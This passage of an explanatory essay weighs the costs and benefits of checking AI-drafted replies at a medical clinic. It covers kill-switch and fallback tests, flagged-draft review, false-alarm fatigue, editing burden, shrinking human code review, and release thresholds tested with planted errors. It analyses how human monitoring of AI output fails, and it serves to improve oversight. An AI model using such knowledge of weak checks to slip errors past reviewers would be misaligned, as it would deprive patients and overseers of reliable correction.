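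The clinic should also check that the system stops when told to. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance reports that several security chiefs tested a kill switch and found that some AI services couldn't stop immediately and took a series of steps to isolate. The clinic should also test switching back to the AI system. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research recalls that companies used to test switching to a backup system but not switching back. At the clinic, switching back would include clearing answered messages from the queue.

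An afternoon without drafts leaves some weaknesses untested. The network and the prescription records are still working, so the test can't reveal problems that would arise if the same fault disabled them too. To test for those, the nurses could spend an hour using only the read-only copy of the records. One clinic's test also doesn't create the rush for agency nurses that would follow a supplier's failure, though the manager can ask the agency how many of its other clients depend on the same product. A single afternoon is also too short to show how tired the nurses would be by the fifth day.

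Regular practice could stop skills from fading between tests. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it, but don't report a trial of this. At the clinic, two nurses could each write the first five medication replies of every shift without AI drafts. That would give the manager 50 timed replies a week, enough to notice if the nurses were getting slower. Those replies wouldn't show how the nurses cope with 100 messages in an afternoon, so the clinic would still need to switch the drafts off occasionally.

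## What checking costs and when it backfires

The sixth premise is that checks and fallbacks prevent more harm than they cost or cause. A check is worthwhile when

errors caught × harm avoided per error > cost of review + cost of false alarms + cost of delay

The cost of checking and the harm from wrong replies need to be measured in the same unit, and the most convenient one at the clinic is minutes of nursing time. Suppose the average wrong reply does as much harm as losing an hour of nursing time. The example leaves out the program that compares doses, so all 20 of the day's wrong drafts are still in the queue.

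A nurse could spend a minute reading each of the 1,000 drafts and catch 30% of the 20 errors. Or she could read only the 100 drafts that software flags as most likely to be wrong. Suppose those 100 contain 16 of the errors and her catch rate stays the same.

| What the nurse reads | Time | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts | 1,000 minutes | 6 | 167 minutes |
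| Only the 100 flagged drafts | 100 minutes | 4.8 | 21 minutes |
| The other 900 drafts | 900 minutes | 1.2 | 750 minutes |

If each error does 60 minutes of harm, reading every draft takes 1,000 minutes and avoids 360 minutes of harm, while reading only the flagged drafts takes 100 minutes and avoids 288. The last row shows why the clinic should judge each extension of a check separately. If each error did 200 minutes of harm, reading every draft would pass the test, because it would avoid 1,200 minutes of harm. But most of that benefit would come from reading the 100 flagged drafts, and the other 900 minutes of reading would avoid only 240 minutes of harm.

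The result depends most on how well the software identifies drafts that contain errors. If it flagged 100 at random, they would contain about two errors, and each catch would again take 167 minutes. The nurse's catch rate matters too, and it would probably rise, because 16% of the flagged drafts contain errors and she has time to read them more slowly. If she spent three minutes on each and caught 60% of the errors, she would catch almost ten in 300 minutes, more than she would by skimming every draft.

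False alarms add to the time both options take. If the nurse wrongly holds 5% of the correct drafts and a doctor spends five minutes on each, that adds about 20 minutes of the doctor's time when she reads only the flagged drafts and 245 when she reads them all. Reading every draft also takes one nurse almost 17 hours, which would delay many replies by a day.

The biggest risk of selective reading is that nobody sees the other four errors. If one of them tells a patient with a heart attack to rest, an average of 60 minutes badly understates the harm. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, gives some reason for caution. Units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that checked all drugs (95% range 2.1 to 18.6). But the figure is unadjusted, and units with many errors may have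 added checks on risky drugs because of them. Units with no second check also didn't have clearly higher odds than units that checked everything, which is hard to explain if unchecked drugs caused the errors. The clinic can find out what its own software misses by reading a small random sample of the unflagged drafts.

### When more warnings catch fewer errors

False-alarm fatigue is people's tendency to stop taking warnings seriously after many have proved wrong. It can make a more sensitive check less useful.

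Suppose the clinic adjusts its software to flag 500 drafts, which contain 19 of the 20 errors. Only one error now goes unread. However, 96% of the flags are false alarms, up from 84%, so the nurse has less reason to suspect any one draft. If she holds a draft only when it is more likely wrong than right, the invented suspicion scores used earlier to show the effect of rare errors give these results:

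| Drafts flagged | Errors among them | Nurse's catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 57% | 9 |
| 500 | 19 | 27% | 5 |

The nurse reads five times as many drafts and catches about half as many errors, even though she is just as attentive. Fatigue would lower her catch rate further. The clinic should therefore record how many of the software's flags are correct, as well as how many errors it flags.

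### Drafts that need rewriting

A draft without errors can also waste time if it doesn't say what the clinician wants to say. If a nurse needs three minutes to write a reply and one minute to read a draft, the draft saves time only if she can edit it in less than two minutes.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the amount of editing with an automated judge. They started from 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system, used most of them to train models, and drew their test sets from the remaining 2,000. The judge compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. It counted matching content as kept, content found only in the clinician's reply as an addition, and content found only in the draft as a deletion. Two measures follow:

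precision = kept / (kept + deleted)

recall = kept / (kept + added)

Drafts from the best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, contained 43% of what the clinician would have written (recall), but she would have deleted 80% of the drafted text (a precision of 20%). Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two measures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. The test set had only 100 messages, which were partly synthetic.

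Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the university's news article about the study, reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing replies themselves. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't time anyone or use their models on live messages, and the article says editing time still has to be measured in future work. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. Physicians he works with say that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

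The score probably overstates the editing, because a clinician may be happy to send a reply that differs from her own. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24, and few nurses would rewrite three-quarters of a colleague's sound reply. It is more worrying that models without special instructions or training asked about symptoms in only 2% of their replies, while clinicians did so in 36%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested the medication might require a change in diet, but a physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A nurse who only looked for false statements could easily have approved the draft.

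*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 healthcare staff at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The AI also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never received a reply, which gave staff more to read for no benefit. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, the median response took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one.

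Time spent on unused drafts can easily cancel the saving of 24 seconds per draft used. Of 1,000 messages, about 200 would get a reply, and if staff used drafts for 19.4% of those, they would save about 16 minutes in total. Spending one second on each of the 961 unused drafts would take up that time. The drafts may not even have caused the 24-second saving, since staff chose when to use them and may have done so for easier messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, an earlier study of 122 physicians in San Diego, found no reduction in reply time, and physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading messages.

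Newer systems may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that drafts from two hospital-managed models needed less editing than drafts from the records company Epic. The comparison covered 51 selected messages and relied on the clinicians' impressions rather than on measured editing time.

Review can also be much quicker than doing the work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that talks to the patient and then gives a physician a draft note and message to check. The physicians needed about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier, comparable study had needed for a full text consultation, even though they thought 40% of the note's sections needed edits likely to matter clinically. The saving probably came from the system questioning the patient, which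 takes longer than writing a reply.

### Twice the code, half the comments

When AI produces more work, people have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company merges it.

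The company reached the target in ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and the total roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
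| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers were doing more than before, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human reviews could have caught few defects, in which case the company was right to drop them. It could also be that AI reviewers caught the same defects, or that the damage hadn't surfaced yet. The researchers warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company's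 target counted merged pull requests, so it would have looked the same in all three cases.

It is unclear how common this pattern is. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects in 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

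### Do safeguards make people careless?

Some critics think that checks can cause an organisation more failures than they prevent. They argue that people take less care because they rely on another check, and that builders accept a weaker system because they expect someone to catch its errors. Managers then cite the check to justify using a system they would otherwise have rejected.

Even if all three are true, the check does harm overall only if errors increase enough to outweigh the ones it catches. A check with catch rate c leaves more failures than no check if the number of errors grows by a factor of more than

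1 / (1 − c)

At a catch rate of 30%, this factor is 1.43, so the clinic would be worse off if its wrong drafts rose from 20 a day to 29. At a catch rate of 90%, wrong drafts would have to rise to more than 200 a day to leave it worse off. The argument is therefore strongest against weak checks that people believe are strong.

#### Relying on another check

There is good evidence that people can become less careful when they see the results of an earlier check. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects correctly and missed five near the end. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups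 searched nearly the whole of each board, so the researchers suspect that the students paired with the robot were looking without paying full attention.

The robot was still useful. If students alone found 84% of all 96 defects, as they did of those five, they would find about 81. The robot and a less attentive student would together find about 94.

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people inspect simulated mammograms one after the other. Second inspectors searched for less time if they could see the first inspector's marks, but not if the marks were hidden. In both cases, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Cymek also cites an experiment in which first inspectors who expected a second inspection found as many flaws as people working alone. So there is better evidence that people slacken after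 someone else's check than before one.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely did them independently. The first nurse had often already told the second nurse something that could influence her check, and these "primed" checks were no better than a single check at reducing errors. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

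Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, a summary of the study, adds that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to. These nurses may have paid more attention because they had chosen to check, though they may have differed in other ways from nurses who didn't.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors. Only one of the review's three good-quality studies found a significant link. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If a hospital got that benefit and double-checking took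 as long as Westbrook and colleagues measured, it would spend about 124 hours on double-checks for each error it prevented. This is a rough estimate because the error and time figures come from different settings, but it shows how much time checking can take per error prevented when errors are rare.

Double-checks can also fail completely. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step together and didn't notice the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. A manager who counts completed double-checks may therefore be counting checks that were done very differently.

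#### Accepting a weaker system

The claim about builders has less direct support. Neither the double-checking studies nor He and colleagues measured whether designers put less work into a system because they expected someone to check it. The experiment with first inspectors counts slightly against the claim, but it tested how much effort individuals made, and a company also responds to costs.

A checker gives a supplier less reason to pay for improvements. Suppose the supplier could halve the clinic's errors from 20 a day to 10. That would prevent ten wrong replies a day without a checker, but only one with a checker that catches 90% of errors. Declining the improvement may be sensible if the 90% figure is accurate. If the true catch rate is 30%, the improvement would have prevented seven wrong replies a day.

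#### Justifying deployment

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that tell people to oversee government algorithms. According to the article, these policies assume without examination that people can do this effectively. They give agencies "a false sense of security" about adopting faulty algorithms, and allow suppliers and agencies to avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. The article recommends moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions.

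This supports the claim about managers, but a survey of policies can't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't promise human oversight. The concern is still credible, because the physicians reviewing drafts in Biro's study caught only about a third of the faulty ones.

### Making release depend on the catch rate

The best reply to this argument is that an organisation can measure its catch rate and refuse to release a system whose checks aren't good enough. Suppose the clinic decides that no more than ten wrong replies a day may reach patients. The catch rate it needs is

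required catch rate = 1 − wrong replies allowed / wrong drafts

If the system produces 20 wrong drafts a day, the checks have to catch half of them to keep the number missed to 10. If the supplier lets the system worsen to 40, the checks have to catch three-quarters, so the supplier can't rely on them to make up for a worse system without anyone noticing. The clinic also has to test the nurses under their usual workload and with all the other checks running, so that the measured catch rate includes any carelessness that comes from trusting the software.

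Cymek explains that airport baggage scanners already do something similar, inserting fake threats into X-ray images to help screeners detect real ones. The clinic can use planted errors too, but it needs a clear result before it relies on them. If the nurses catch 20 of 30 planted errors, the clinic can be fairly confident that their catch rate is above half, because nurses who caught half on average would do that well only about 5% of the time. Catching 16 would not be enough to support that conclusion.

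This reply works only if managers accept a bad result. They could raise the limit from 10 to 15 when the nurses fail, or plant only easy errors. A doctor with no stake in the launch should therefore set the limit beforehand and choose the errors. The clinic also has to repeat the test while the system is in use. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to set targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, as well as for output, and to decide in advance which code can be released without human review.

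### When not to use the system

An organisation also has to compare the system and its checks with doing the work in another way. Writing 1,000 replies by hand takes the clinic's nurses 3,000 minutes. If they made no errors that matter and the AI drafts needed no editing, the options would compare like this:

| How the clinic uses the drafts | Nursing time saved | Wrong replies sent | Average harm per wrong reply that cancels the saving |
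|---|---|---|---|
| Sends them all unread | 3,000 minutes | 20 | 150 minutes |
| Reads them all for a minute | 2,000 minutes | 14 | 143 minutes |
| Reads the 100 flagged drafts | 2,900 minutes | 15.2 | 191 minutes |

If a wrong reply does more than about three hours' worth of harm on average, none of these options is worthwhile. Skimming every draft leaves the clinic slightly worse off than sending them unread, because it gives up a third of the time saved to catch six errors. These figures assume that nurses never make mistakes, which is too generous. If nurses sent ten wrong replies a day, reading the flagged drafts would add only about five, and each of those would have to do more than nine hours' worth of harm to cancel out the time saved.

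Averages of this kind don't work for errors that do irreversible harm, so the clinic needs a limit on those errors however much time the system saves. If no check it can carry out keeps the system within that limit, it shouldn't use the system for that task. It also shouldn't use the system if a proper check takes as long as the work. For a message about chest pain, a nurse might need two minutes to read the message and the patient's record and make her own judgment, and another minute to correct the draft. She could have written the reply in those three minutes without being influenced by the draft.

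The clinic can turn off drafts for messages about symptoms and messages that need no reply, and keep them for questions about opening hours. But if it has too few nurses to answer the symptom messages by hand, some patients will wait for days, and a late reply about chest pain can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The clinic would then have to hire another nurse or tell those patients to phone.
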